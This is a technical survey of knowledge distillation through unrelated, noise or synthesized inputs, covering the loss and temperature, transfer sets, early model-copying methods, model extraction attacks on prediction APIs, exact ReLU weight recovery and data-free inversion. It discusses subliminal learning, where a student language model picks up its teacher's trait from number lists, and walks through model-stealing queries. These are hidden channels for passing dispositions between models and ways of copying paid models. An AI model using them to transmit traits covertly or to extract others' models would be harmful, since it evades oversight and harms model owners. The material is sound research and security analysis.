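# Distillation through unrelated, random or out-of-distribution inputs

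## Distillation, transfer sets and what counts as an unrelated input

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The training inputs can be unrelated to the teacher's task. For example, a student trained only on random noise can learn to read handwritten digits, and a language model trained only on lists of numbers can pick up its teacher's preference for owls.

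Developers mostly use distillation to save computation. A large network, or an ensemble of networks whose predictions are averaged, is accurate but takes a lot of computation to run. A small network trained to imitate it is often more accurate than the same small network after ordinary training. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and its usual form. In its experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs.

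In the same paper, Hinton and colleagues identify what a network has learned with its mapping from inputs to outputs, rather than with its weights, as people tend to do. A network with a quite different architecture could carry out the same mapping. This view matters for distillation through odd inputs because the mapping covers them too. A digit classifier maps static to some output just as it maps a 7 to some output, and a student can copy either part of the mapping.

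### Soft labels, temperature and the loss

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Write vᵢ for the teacher's logit for class i, zᵢ for the student's, and T for a number called the temperature. The teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q are then

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)  and  qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

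The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the probabilities. An input's soft label is the full set of probabilities the teacher assigns to the classes. A hard label is a single class, usually the most probable one.

In the notation of Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, lightly adapted, the student minimizes

L = α · (−log q_y) + (1 − α) · T² · (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ).

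The α term is the usual penalty for giving low probability to the true label y, computed at T = 1. The other term is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, which is smallest when the two agree. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. The gradients of the teacher-matching term shrink as 1/T², so the factor T² keeps changes in temperature from shifting that balance.

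Suppose the only classes are the digits 2, 3 and 7, and the input is a 2 with a curl that makes it look a little like a 3.

| | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities at T = 1 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Teacher's probabilities at T = 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student's logits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Student's probabilities at T = 3 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

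With α = 0, the loss is about 7.98, compared with 7.49 for a student that matches the teacher exactly. The gradient on each student logit is proportional to q − p, which here is −0.089, −0.033 and +0.122, so a training step raises the logits for 2 and 3 and lowers the one for 7. If we replace the soft label with the hard label "2" and set T = 1, the step still raises the logit for 2, but it lowers those for 3 and 7 by the same amount, so the student no longer learns that the input resembles a 3.

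Real classifiers' probabilities are far more lopsided than this. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, one image of a 2 gets a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another gets the reverse. Such differences barely affect the loss at T = 1, so distillation uses a higher temperature. When T is very large and both sets of logits average zero, the gradient is approximately (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²) for N classes. Distillation then minimizes the squared difference between the two sets of logits, with equal weight on every class, including those to which the teacher assigns almost no probability.

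For a language model, predicting each next token is a classification whose classes are the tokens of its vocabulary. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, separates soft distillation, where the student trains on the teacher's whole next-token distribution, from hard distillation, where it sees only the tokens the teacher sampled. Because these hard labels are sampled, their frequencies approach the teacher's probabilities over many samples, so a large enough text gradually reveals some of the information that a soft label provides immediately.

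### Why the inputs need no true labels

The transfer set is the set of inputs used to query the teacher and train the student. It can be the teacher's own training data, but Hinton and colleagues noted that it could consist entirely of unlabeled data. The true label y appears only in the α term of the loss, so setting α to zero leaves the teacher's outputs as the only training targets.

Unrelated inputs have no correct label among the teacher's classes, so the student can be trained only on the teacher's outputs. For example, a teacher trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, must divide its probability among those classes even when shown a house number. Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, drop the true-label term from the loss for this reason. The student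 can still learn from the teacher's output if it is informative about how the teacher computes.

Hinton and colleagues tested how much a student can learn about a class absent from the transfer set by removing every 3 from a set of handwritten digits. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of the errors came from its learned bias for the class "3", which was much too low. After they raised that bias by 3.5, the student classified 98.6% of the threes correctly. It had presumably learned most of what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. In a more extreme version, the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s. That student got 47.3% of the test set wrong, or 13.2% after a similar correction to the biases for those two digits. All of these inputs were still handwritten digits, though, and a transfer set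 can differ much more from the original training data.

### How a transfer set can leave the training data

Heavy augmentation distorts real pictures. In ordinary training, the label must still fit the picture after the distortion, which limits how far augmentation can go. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, removed this limit by giving the teacher and student the same distorted picture. They crop photographs heavily, then blend pairs of them in a proportion drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A blend of two flowers has no proper label, but the student can still match the teacher's output for it. They call this approach function matching, because the student should give the teacher's output on every input shown to both, whatever the input depicts. Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, made an entire transfer set from a single photograph by cropping,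 rotating, shearing and recoloring it.

The inputs can also be real pictures of something else. Beyer and colleagues trained a student to classify pets using only photographs of food, with the teacher's pet-breed probabilities as soft labels. The student reached roughly 30% accuracy on real pets, compared with under 3% for guessing among the 37 classes. Nayak and colleagues used pictures of street house numbers for a CIFAR-10 teacher, and also ready-made computer graphics. Such datasets can be unrelated to different degrees. ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, includes pets, and Beyer and colleagues found that it worked about as well as pet pictures, given long enough training.

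Synthesized inputs are produced using the teacher itself. One method starts with a random image and adjusts its pixels until the teacher assigns some class a high probability. Another trains a generator, a network that turns random vectors into inputs. "Data-free distillation" usually refers to methods like these, which don't use the teacher's training data. Nayak and colleagues observe that the images often look nothing like that data, but they are unrelated only in appearance, because the teacher's weights are used to produce them.

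Plain noise images are made without a camera or the teacher. Each pixel is a random number, say between 0 and 1. A student distilled from a digit classifier on these images can still exceed 80% accuracy on real digits.

### Unrelated input, unrelated output, unrelated behavior

In every case so far, the student matched the outputs that the teacher uses for its own task. The food pictures were unrelated to pets, but the soft labels were probabilities of pet breeds, and the test was to name pet breeds. Only the input was unrelated to the task. The output that the student matches and the behavior tested afterwards can also be unrelated, and much confusion about the recent results comes from failing to distinguish these three cases.

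*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference using a small network whose hidden layers feed two output layers, or heads. The class head has ten logits, one per digit, and the auxiliary head has extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns digits through its class head, while its auxiliary head keeps its initial random weights. The student then receives noise images and learns to match only the teacher's auxiliary outputs, while its own class head stays untrained. Finally, the experimenters test the student on real digits using its class head. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), which analyzes the same arrangement, notes that the student never sees the digit images, their labels or the teacher's digit logits during training. It still scores well above chance. Three auxiliary outputs are enough for more than 50% accuracy, against 10% for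 guessing, according to the summary of the original 2025 experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026).

Training on the auxiliary outputs improves the class head indirectly, because both heads take the same last hidden layer as input. The auxiliary outputs are in effect random projections of that layer, so learning to match them moves the student's hidden layer toward the teacher's. This helps only if the student's class head already suits the teacher's hidden layer, which is one reason the starting weights of the two networks matter so much in this literature.

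Related and unrelated outputs are harder to separate in language models. In the owl experiment, a teacher that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists acquires the preference. This report uses "trait transfer" for a student acquiring a disposition from outputs whose content is unrelated to it; most papers call this subliminal learning. The numbers have no content related to owls, but a language model produces both the token "7" and the word "owl" through the same vocabulary head. Brockers and colleagues name this shared head as the main obstacle to isolating the mechanism in language models.

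| Experiment | Input during training | Output the student matches | Behavior tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets learned from food (Beyer and colleagues) | Unrelated: photographs of food | Related: pet-breed probabilities | Naming pet breeds, the job of those same outputs |
| Digits learned through auxiliary outputs (Brockers and colleagues) | Unrelated: noise | Unrelated: outputs with no part in the task | Reading digits, through a head the student never trained |
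| Owls learned from numbers (*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*) | Unrelated: requests for numbers | Unrelated in content, though from the shared vocabulary head | Preferring owls, which no number describes |

This sorting makes some published contrasts look less sharp. Brockers and colleagues argue that subliminal learning differs from data-free distillation because the latter optimizes its inputs to resemble the training data, whereas subliminal learning works with arbitrary noise. That description fits most data-free methods, but Nayak and colleagues had already distilled from arbitrary noise in 2020, so the newer element in the digit experiment is the output rather than the input.

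### Accuracy, fidelity and access to the teacher

A student's accuracy is how often its predictions are correct, while its fidelity is how closely they match its teacher's, whether or not the teacher is correct. Stanton and colleagues measure fidelity by the share of test inputs on which both networks predict the same class, and by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predicted probabilities, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

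High agreement between two networks does not prove that one learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70% because both are often right. Stanton and colleagues therefore use a control, a second student trained by the same procedure from a different teacher. In their experiments, this control often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did.

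They also found that accuracy and fidelity can move in opposite directions. When the teacher and student had the same architecture and were trained to classify images from the hundred-class CIFAR-100 dataset, adding synthetic images to the transfer set raised the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy. The student had been more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the two disagree. Even with the largest transfer set, agreement was below 80% on test images, compared with 95% on the transfer set. Adding noise or out-of-distribution images to the transfer set made every measure worse, apparently because the matching problem became harder to optimize, although any additional input should in principle help determine the teacher's function. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, report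 a similar split in language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, where students' scores on mathematical reasoning had no statistically significant correlation with their agreement with the teacher.

A preference for a particular animal has no right answer, so only the student's fidelity to the teacher can be measured, not its accuracy. That fidelity may be limited to a very narrow range of questions, as when a student acquires the teacher's preference for owls and little else.

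An experimenter's options also depend on access to the teacher. White-box access includes the teacher's weights and gradients, and is needed to adjust an input's pixels through the teacher. Black-box access means seeing only its outputs, as a customer of a commercial model does, and is enough for distilling with noise or photographs of food. Those outputs may be limited to the top few classes or a single label. When Asano and Saeed trained a CIFAR-100 student on patches of one picture, it reached 68.7% accuracy with full soft labels, 64.7% with only the teacher's top five predictions and 60.8% with only the top class (hard labels). The student therefore kept most of its accuracy with hard labels, even though the patches contained almost none of the target objects.

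That was known in 2021, but trait transfer through number lists still came as a surprise in 2025, and it is fair to ask whether it should have. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* argues that transfer is to be expected when the student sees the teacher's full distribution, but needs explaining when it sees only sampled tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) brings the new result closer to the old ones by treating the teacher as essentially a random network when it generates the data. Someone who had read the earlier papers on noise, synthesized pictures and distorted photographs would have expected a student to learn its teacher's task from meaningless inputs, but it is much less clear that they would have expected a student to pick up its teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers.

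## Copying simple models by querying them on made-up inputs, 1995–2016

Researchers were labeling made-up inputs with trained models about twenty years before this practice became known as distillation. At first they wanted a copy that people could read, and later one that took less computation to run. By 2016, security researchers were showing that customers could copy a model they were supposed to pay for. Most of the models were small and took a row of a table as input, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. For the simplest models, one can work out exactly what a made-up input reveals.

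### Decision trees extracted from networks

Early methods for explaining a neural network searched for if-then rules that described its behavior. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) instead treated rule extraction as a learning problem. The network can label any input, so the supply of labeled examples is unlimited.

The same two researchers then presented TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). It copies a network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about an input's features. Ordinary tree-building algorithms choose each question using only the training examples that reach that point in the tree, so they have fewer examples to use at each deeper level. Suppose the first questions in a tree for heart disease are about age and blood pressure, and only 20 patients in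 the data are over 60 with normal pressure. An ordinary algorithm must use those 20 to choose the next question for that group. TREPAN makes up more such patients and labels them with the network's diagnoses. It draws each feature at random from that feature's own distribution in the training data, within the limits set by the earlier answers.

In the experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question. The heart-disease data covered only 303 patients, so made-up patients outnumbered real ones at every question in that tree. Because TREPAN draws the features separately, some made-up patients combine values that never occur together in reality. The network can label these patients, but a tree limited to 15 questions may waste some on them.

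| Data | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree (C4.5) | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than ordinary ones on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. On real test examples, the tree and the network agreed 94% of the time for heart disease. Two-class classifiers with the same accuracies and independent errors would agree about 72% of the time, so this is good evidence that the tree copied the network. The evidence is much weaker for promoters, where agreement was 85.7% and independent errors would give 81%.

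TREPAN used only hard labels. *Using A Neural Network to Approximate An Ensemble of Classifiers*, by Zeng and Martinez (2000), switched to soft ones. The teacher was an ensemble of ten networks, and the soft label for an input was the share of the ten votes that each class received. Zeng and Martinez trained the student, a single network, on 500 made-up examples, again drawing each feature separately. Across 16 datasets, students with soft labels averaged 78.8% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for the ensemble, 78.1% for students with hard labels, and 77.1% for single networks trained on the original data. The soft-label students agreed with the ensemble on 93.7% of test examples, but the networks trained on the original data already agreed with it on 88.5%.

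### MUNGE

Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model Compression*, wanted to replace very large ensembles, made of many kinds of model, with one small network. Hinton and colleagues credit Caruana and his collaborators with showing that this was possible. The method needs a lot of unlabeled data, and often there is none left over once the ensemble has been through training. Their solution was MUNGE, an algorithm that makes new examples by mixing existing ones. The blog post *Model Compression and MUNGE* gives a version in Python for continuous attributes, which works as follows:

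1. Copy the training inputs, with every attribute scaled to run from 0 to 1.
2. Take an example e and find its nearest neighbor e′.
3. Go through the attributes. With probability p, replace e's value with a random draw from a normal distribution centered on the neighbor's value, and replace the neighbor's value with a draw centered on e's old one. The standard deviation of both draws is the difference between the two values divided by a constant s.
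4. Do this for every example, then start again from a fresh copy of the data until there are enough new examples.

Categorical attributes have no values in between, so the method swaps them between the two examples. The ensemble then labels all the new examples, and the small network trains on them.

For instance, take e = (0.2, 0.7), e′ = (0.3, 0.5) and s = 2, and suppose only the first attribute is randomly selected. Its new value in e comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.05. The result might be (0.28, 0.7), a new combination that is still close to two real examples. A high p and a low s move the new examples further from the data, and according to the blog post, the output is very sensitive to both.

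Caruana said compression made models "1000 times smaller and faster with little or no loss in accuracy", as quoted in FastML's *Geoff Hinton's Dark Knowledge*. The 2006 paper also tested examples drawn from a statistical model fitted to the data. According to *Distilling Model Knowledge* (Papamakarios, 2015), this was a weak naive Bayes model, which makes strong assumptions about the independence of the attributes, and it performed worse.

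Papamakarios made a similar comparison with handwritten digits, using inputs that included samples from a better density model and pure noise. The teacher was an ensemble of 30 networks with 98.67% accuracy. The student had a tenth as many hidden units as one of those networks and learned from soft labels on one of three kinds of input.

| Student's training inputs | Accuracy on real digits |
|---|---|
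| The original training images | 97.46% |
| Images from a generative model trained on those images | 97.60% |
| Gaussian noise, independent for each pixel | 91.98% |

Papamakarios included noise mainly to show how much the choice of inputs matters, and wrote that random inputs are rarely a good idea. Yet the student trained on noise reached 92% accuracy without ever seeing a digit, and its accuracy still seemed to be rising when training stopped. When the student was trained on noise to match the slopes of the teacher's log-probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves, its accuracy fell to 64%.

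### Why the synthetic data stayed close to the real data

*Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) explains MUNGE as a few steps of Gibbs sampling, a procedure that repeatedly redraws one feature given the values of all the others. MUNGE estimates which values are likely from near neighbors. More steps make the new examples more varied, but unless the estimates are perfect, each step can also take the examples further from the real distribution.

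Their analysis puts this trade-off into a formula. Let p be the distribution of real inputs and q that of synthetic ones, and let the mismatch between teacher and student on any input lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

mismatch on real inputs ≤ mismatch on m synthetic inputs + √((V − log δ)/m) + ‖p − q‖₁,

where V depends on how complex a function the student can represent. Generating more examples shrinks the square root. It does nothing for the last term, which measures how far the synthetic distribution is from the real one and reaches 2 when they do not overlap. Noise images and digits hardly overlap at all, so for them the formula only says that the mismatch is below about 2, when it cannot exceed 1 anyway. It neither predicts Papamakarios's 92% nor rules it out.

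Other experiments support the idea that a student benefits from new inputs as well as from better labels. Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018), in *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, copied a forest of 500 decision trees into a single tree. One task was to predict which web pages would remain interesting, scored so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The single tree scored 0.731 when trained on the true labels, 0.856 with the forest's outputs on the same examples, and 0.878 with MUNGE data. It did slightly better, at 0.882, with data from a generator trained to imitate the real data. The forest itself scored 0.889. Liu and colleagues point out that the teacher can label any new input, so the only limit on information about it is how many queries the experimenter can make.

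Soft labels also helped here. On the tasks with more than two classes, Fakoor and colleagues found that MUNGE averaged 82.8% accuracy with soft labels. With hard labels it averaged 81.0%, barely better than the 80.8% from ordinary training without copying.

### An exact copy from d + 1 queries

For a logistic model, the inputs do not have to resemble real data at all. Such a model has d input features, a weight for each and a constant β, and it computes the probability

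p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β))).

Rearranging gives log(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β, so each query yields one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) observed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that d + 1 independent queries are necessary and sufficient to recover the whole model. A purely linear model needs no rearranging, because its output is already the right-hand side.

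Suppose a bank's model computes the probability of approving a loan from two features, income in tens of thousands of dollars and years in the current job. Someone who does not know the weights sends it three queries.

| Query (income, years) | Probability | log(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1192 | −2 | β = −2 |
| (−2, 0) | 0.0474 | −3 | −2w₁ + β = −3 |
| (0, 300) | 0.9820 | 4 | 300w₂ + β = 4 |

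The solution is w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.02 and β = −2. The copy also matches the original on ordinary applicants, even though one of these made-up applicants earns minus $20,000 and another has spent 300 years in the same job. For someone with an income of $40,000 and ten years in the job, both models compute 0.5 · 4 + 0.02 · 10 − 2 = 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of 55%.

This works only if the queries are independent and the probabilities are precise enough. For d = 2, independence means that the three points don't lie on one line. If the third query had been (5, 0), years in the job would have been zero in all three queries and w₂ would remain unknown. An applicant with 10,000 years in the job gets a probability that rounds to 1, which makes that query's equation useless.

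Tramèr and colleagues tested this on logistic models they had trained on a range of datasets. The copies matched the originals' classifications on every input tested, and the probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. Copying a model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the original was trained on. At 2016 prices, a copy would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service.

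They then tried small neural networks with 20 hidden units. The equations are no longer linear, so they fitted a student network by gradient descent to the teacher's probabilities on randomly chosen inputs. This is distillation with random inputs, although their aim was to steal the model. One of the networks had 2,225 parameters. With 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with it more often on real test examples (98.2%) than on random inputs (94.3%). With 11,125 queries, both figures were above 99.9%. Copying still worked when the teacher returned only hard labels, but it could take up to 100 times as many queries.

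### Why the guarantee does not extend to deep networks

These network copies came with no guarantee. Gradient descent can settle on a student that fits the queries imperfectly, and even a perfect fit may not be enough. Consider two functions built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise:

f(x) = max(0, x)  and  g(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, x − 10).

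Two queries at different points are enough to determine a straight line, but not a function that bends. For example, two functions can be identical for every x up to 10, where one of them bends, so that at x = 20 the first gives 20 and the second 30. Someone who made a million queries between 0 and 5 could not tell them apart. A deep network has many such bends, so a student that matches it perfectly on one region of inputs can differ from it in another.

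The student's behavior in the other region depends on its architecture, initialization and training. A network uses the same weights on noise as on digits, so matching the teacher on noise also constrains what the student does with digits. This may be why Papamakarios's student did so well. Experiments are needed to determine how tight that constraint is. Some later methods copy image networks by training a generator to find inputs where student and teacher still disagree. Others copy text models using nonsense queries.

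### Recovering ReLU networks exactly

The bends also make an exact copy possible for some small networks. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) argues that a student trained in the usual way can't reproduce all of its teacher's mistakes, and recovers the weights directly instead. A ReLU network is linear between bends, so an attacker can query inputs along a line and look for points where the slope of the output changes because a unit switches on or off. The changes in slope at each point reveal that unit's weights up to a multiplying factor, and repeating this for every unit recovers the first layer. The method needs only ordinary queries, but it applies to two-layer networks and assumes double-precision outputs.

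The sign of each unit is harder to find. For example, 6 · max(0, x − 2) and 6 · max(0, 2 − x) both bend at x = 2, where both slopes rise by 6. According to *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extraction a three-Layer ReLU Network* (2021), earlier methods either limited the width of the network or tried every combination of signs, and the number of combinations doubles with each unit. Its algorithm avoids this and recovers three-layer networks in polynomial time.

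For deeper networks, a method that Rolnick and Körding published in 2020 can recover the exact weights, apart from changes that leave the function the same, if the network's linear regions satisfy a certain assumption. *Universal Joint Approximation of Manifolds and Densities by Simple Injective Flows* (2021) notes that there is no simple way to check this assumption, even when the weights are known. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) extends recovery to other activation functions and to networks whose layer widths are unknown.

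Even in recent work, a recovered network may be reliable only in part of the input space. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) restricts recovery to a chosen region and introduces a measure called coverage, the fraction of that region where the copy has all the weights that matter. To estimate it, the attacker runs many random inputs through the network and counts how many depend on missing weights. A count of recovered weights would be misleading, because a copy that lacks 1% of them can be wrong on far more than 1% of inputs. These attacks choose their queries to find the bends, whereas in ordinary distillation the student trains on whatever inputs the experimenter supplies, which may not reach the bends that matter on the test.

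## Inputs rebuilt from statistics the teacher has stored, from 2017

With access to a teacher's weights, an experimenter can build the queries instead of guessing them. Ordinary training changes a network's weights and leaves the images alone. Model inversion holds the weights fixed and changes the image. It starts from random noise x and repeatedly adjusts the pixels by gradient descent,

x ← x − η · ∇ₓ ℓ(T(x), t),

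where T(x) is the teacher's response, t is the response the experimenter wants, ℓ measures the gap between them and η is the step size. After hundreds or thousands of steps the image joins the transfer set, and the student trains on the teacher's soft label for it.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but a target output of ten class probabilities that sum to one imposes only nine conditions on them. Vast numbers of images meet those conditions, and many of them teach a student almost nothing. The main methods therefore add conditions based on statistics the teacher has stored from its training.

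### Saved activation records

Lopes, Fenu and Starner (2017), in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that whoever trains a network should publish a summary of its internal activations along with it. Others could then compress a face-recognition model, say, without ever seeing the faces. In the simplest version the summary holds the mean and covariance of the logits over the training set, and the reconstruction goes as follows:

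1. Draw a vector of target activations from a normal distribution with the recorded mean and covariance, and set any negative values to zero.
2. Start from noise whose pixels have the same mean and variance as the training images.
3. Adjust the pixels to reduce the squared difference between the teacher's activations and the target.
4. Repeat until there are enough images to train the student.

Many different images produce the same top-layer activations, so a second version records the statistics of every layer and minimizes

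Σₗ (1/nₗ) · ‖φₗ(x) − aₗ‖²,

where φₗ(x) is layer l's activation, aₗ is the target drawn for that layer, and dividing by the number of units nₗ keeps wide layers from dominating. The targets for different layers come from independent draws, as *The Knowledge Within* (2019) notes, so there may be no image that produces all of them at once. A third version saves compressed copies of the network's actual activations. It expresses them in a basis computed from the connection weights and keeps only the largest coefficients, about 10% of them, either for the whole network or for each pair of layers separately.

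Lopes and colleagues tested these records on MNIST with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, as the teacher and a student with half as many filters. After ordinary training, the teacher scored 98.91% and the student 98.65%.

| What the record contains | Accuracy of the student trained on rebuilt images |
|---|---|
| Statistics of the top layer | 77.30% |
| Statistics of all layers | 85.61% |
| Compressed activations, whole network | 90.28% |
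| Compressed activations, each pair of layers | 92.47% |

Plain noise can work about as well as inputs rebuilt from statistics. Wang (2021), in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Soft Targeted Transfer Set Synthesis*, trained a student of the same design on random pixels and reached 87.58%, more than either version based on statistics. The comparison is loose, because Wang's student trained for 2,000 epochs (passes through the transfer set) while the students of Lopes and colleagues trained for 30, but it suggests that the early reconstructions were less useful than they seemed at the time.

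Lopes and colleagues also tried a larger network on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, training it to recognize one attribute that about half the faces have. The best student trained on rebuilt images scored 77.56%, compared with 81.59% after ordinary training. A student distilled on the real photographs scored only 69.53%, but something probably went wrong in that run, so the comparison is poor evidence that rebuilt faces are better than real ones.

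Later work tried to use smaller records. *Dream Distillation*, which *EdgeAI* (2019) summarizes, needs cluster centers and principal components from a single layer, computed on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images. Somebody still has to compute this record while the data is available, and few published models come with one.

### Target labels from the final layer's weights

Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks*, did without a saved record. They are largely the same group that distilled from house numbers a year later. Their method gets its prior information from the teacher's last layer, where each class k has a vector of weights w_k. The more closely the preceding layer's activations line up with w_k, the higher the logit for class k, so w_k serves as a template for the class. Classes with similar templates should be ones that the teacher finds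 similar:

C(i, j) = wᵢ · wⱼ / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖).

The rest of the method uses these similarities to choose plausible soft labels and then builds an image for each.

1. For each class k, take the row of C with its similarities to every class, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply the row by a factor β and use the result as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of probabilities that sum to one. Draw a soft label y from it.
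3. Start from a noise image and adjust its pixels until the teacher's output, at temperature 20, is close to y.
4. Train the student on the finished images to match the teacher's outputs, with rotations, flips and similar distortions for variety.

Suppose there are four classes and the rescaled similarities of "cat" to cat, dog, frog and truck are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and almost 0. The average soft label drawn for "cat" is these numbers divided by their sum, or 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and almost 0. This reflects the fact that a cat may look a bit like a dog but not like a truck. The factor β controls how much individual labels differ from this average. When β is large they stay close to the average, and when it is very small nearly all the probability in each label falls on a single class. Nayak and colleagues made half their images with β = 1 and half with β = 0.1. Images built for labels with all the probability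 on one class made much worse transfer sets.

| Data | Teacher | Student, ordinary training | Student, distilled on real data | Student, synthesized images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.34% | 98.92% | 99.25% | 98.77% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.84% | 89.43% | 89.66% | 79.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.03% | 80.04% | 80.08% | 69.56% |

On digits, the student lost almost no accuracy when trained on 24,000 synthesized images instead of 60,000 real ones. On the two harder datasets, its accuracy was about ten points lower than with ordinary training.

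Wang blamed part of this shortfall on the Dirichlet draws, and found that in 20% to 40% of them the most probable class was not the intended one. In the cat example, this happens because a very small β puts almost all the probability on one class, and that class is "cat" only half the time. The mismatch doesn't give the student false labels, since the student trains on the teacher's actual output for the image, but it does leave the procedure with poor control over which images it makes.

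Wang's replacement models the features of an earlier layer, the second-last fully connected one. It draws a feature vector from a normal distribution, with correlations computed from the weights in the same way as C, and passes the vector through the rest of the teacher to get a soft label. It then adjusts the noise image to bring the teacher's output closer to that label, with a bonus for strong activations in the last convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, a student trained this way scored 73.91%, against 75.29% for ordinary training and 78.56% for the teacher. A version that applied the normal distribution to the output layer, without the bonus, reached 71.95%, so moving to an earlier layer accounts for only part of the improvement.

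### Batch-normalization statistics

Most convolutional image networks of the time already contained something like the record that Lopes and colleagues had asked for. During training, a batch-normalization layer rescales each channel of activations using the mean and variance of the current batch of images, and keeps running averages of both for later use. The published model includes these averages, which roughly summarize the training images at every depth of the network.

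Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, used them in a method called DeepInversion. *The Knowledge Within* put the same statistics to similar use in the same month. DeepInversion picks a class y, starts a batch of images x̂ as Gaussian noise, and minimizes

−log T_y(x̂) + α₁ · TV(x̂) + α₂ · ‖x̂‖ + α₃ · Σₗ (‖μₗ(x̂) − mₗ‖ + ‖σₗ²(x̂) − vₗ‖).

The first term pushes the images toward ones the teacher classifies as y. TV, the total variation, measures how much neighboring pixels differ, and the next term discourages extreme pixel values. These three terms make up the objective of DeepDream, an earlier method for generating images with a classifier. The final sum is new and compares the batch's channel means μₗ and variances σₗ² with the stored ones, mₗ and vₗ, at each layer l.

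Take one layer with two channels and a batch of two images, each of which produces a single activation per channel.

| Channel | Stored mean | Stored variance | Activations in the two images | Batch mean | Batch variance | Gap in mean | Gap in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 and 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The penalty for this layer is √(3² + 4²) + √(0² + 4²) = 5 + 4 = 9. Gradient descent changes the pixels of both images to reduce it. If the activations reach 0 and 2 in channel A and −2 and 2 in channel B, all four statistics match and the penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero if channel B's values are swapped, with 2 in the first image and −2 in the second, but this gives a different pair of images. The penalty constrains each channel's statistics over the batch but not how channels vary together within an image, which the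 covariances of Lopes and colleagues did record.

Even so, it made a very large difference on CIFAR-10, where Yin and colleagues added the terms one at a time and trained a new student after each addition. VGG and ResNet are families of convolutional networks, and the number in a network's name is its number of layers.

| Terms used to make the images | VGG-11 student of a VGG-11 teacher | ResNet-18 student of a ResNet-34 teacher |
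|---|---|---|
| Class label only | 13.55% | 13.61% |
| With the smoothness and size terms (DeepDream) | 36.59% | 29.98% |
| With the batch-normalization term (DeepInversion) | 84.16% | 91.43% |
| With student–teacher disagreement (adaptive DeepInversion) | 90.78% | 93.26% |
| *The teacher itself* | *92.34%* | *95.42%* |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the students learned almost nothing from images made with the class label alone, even though the teacher classified those images as intended.

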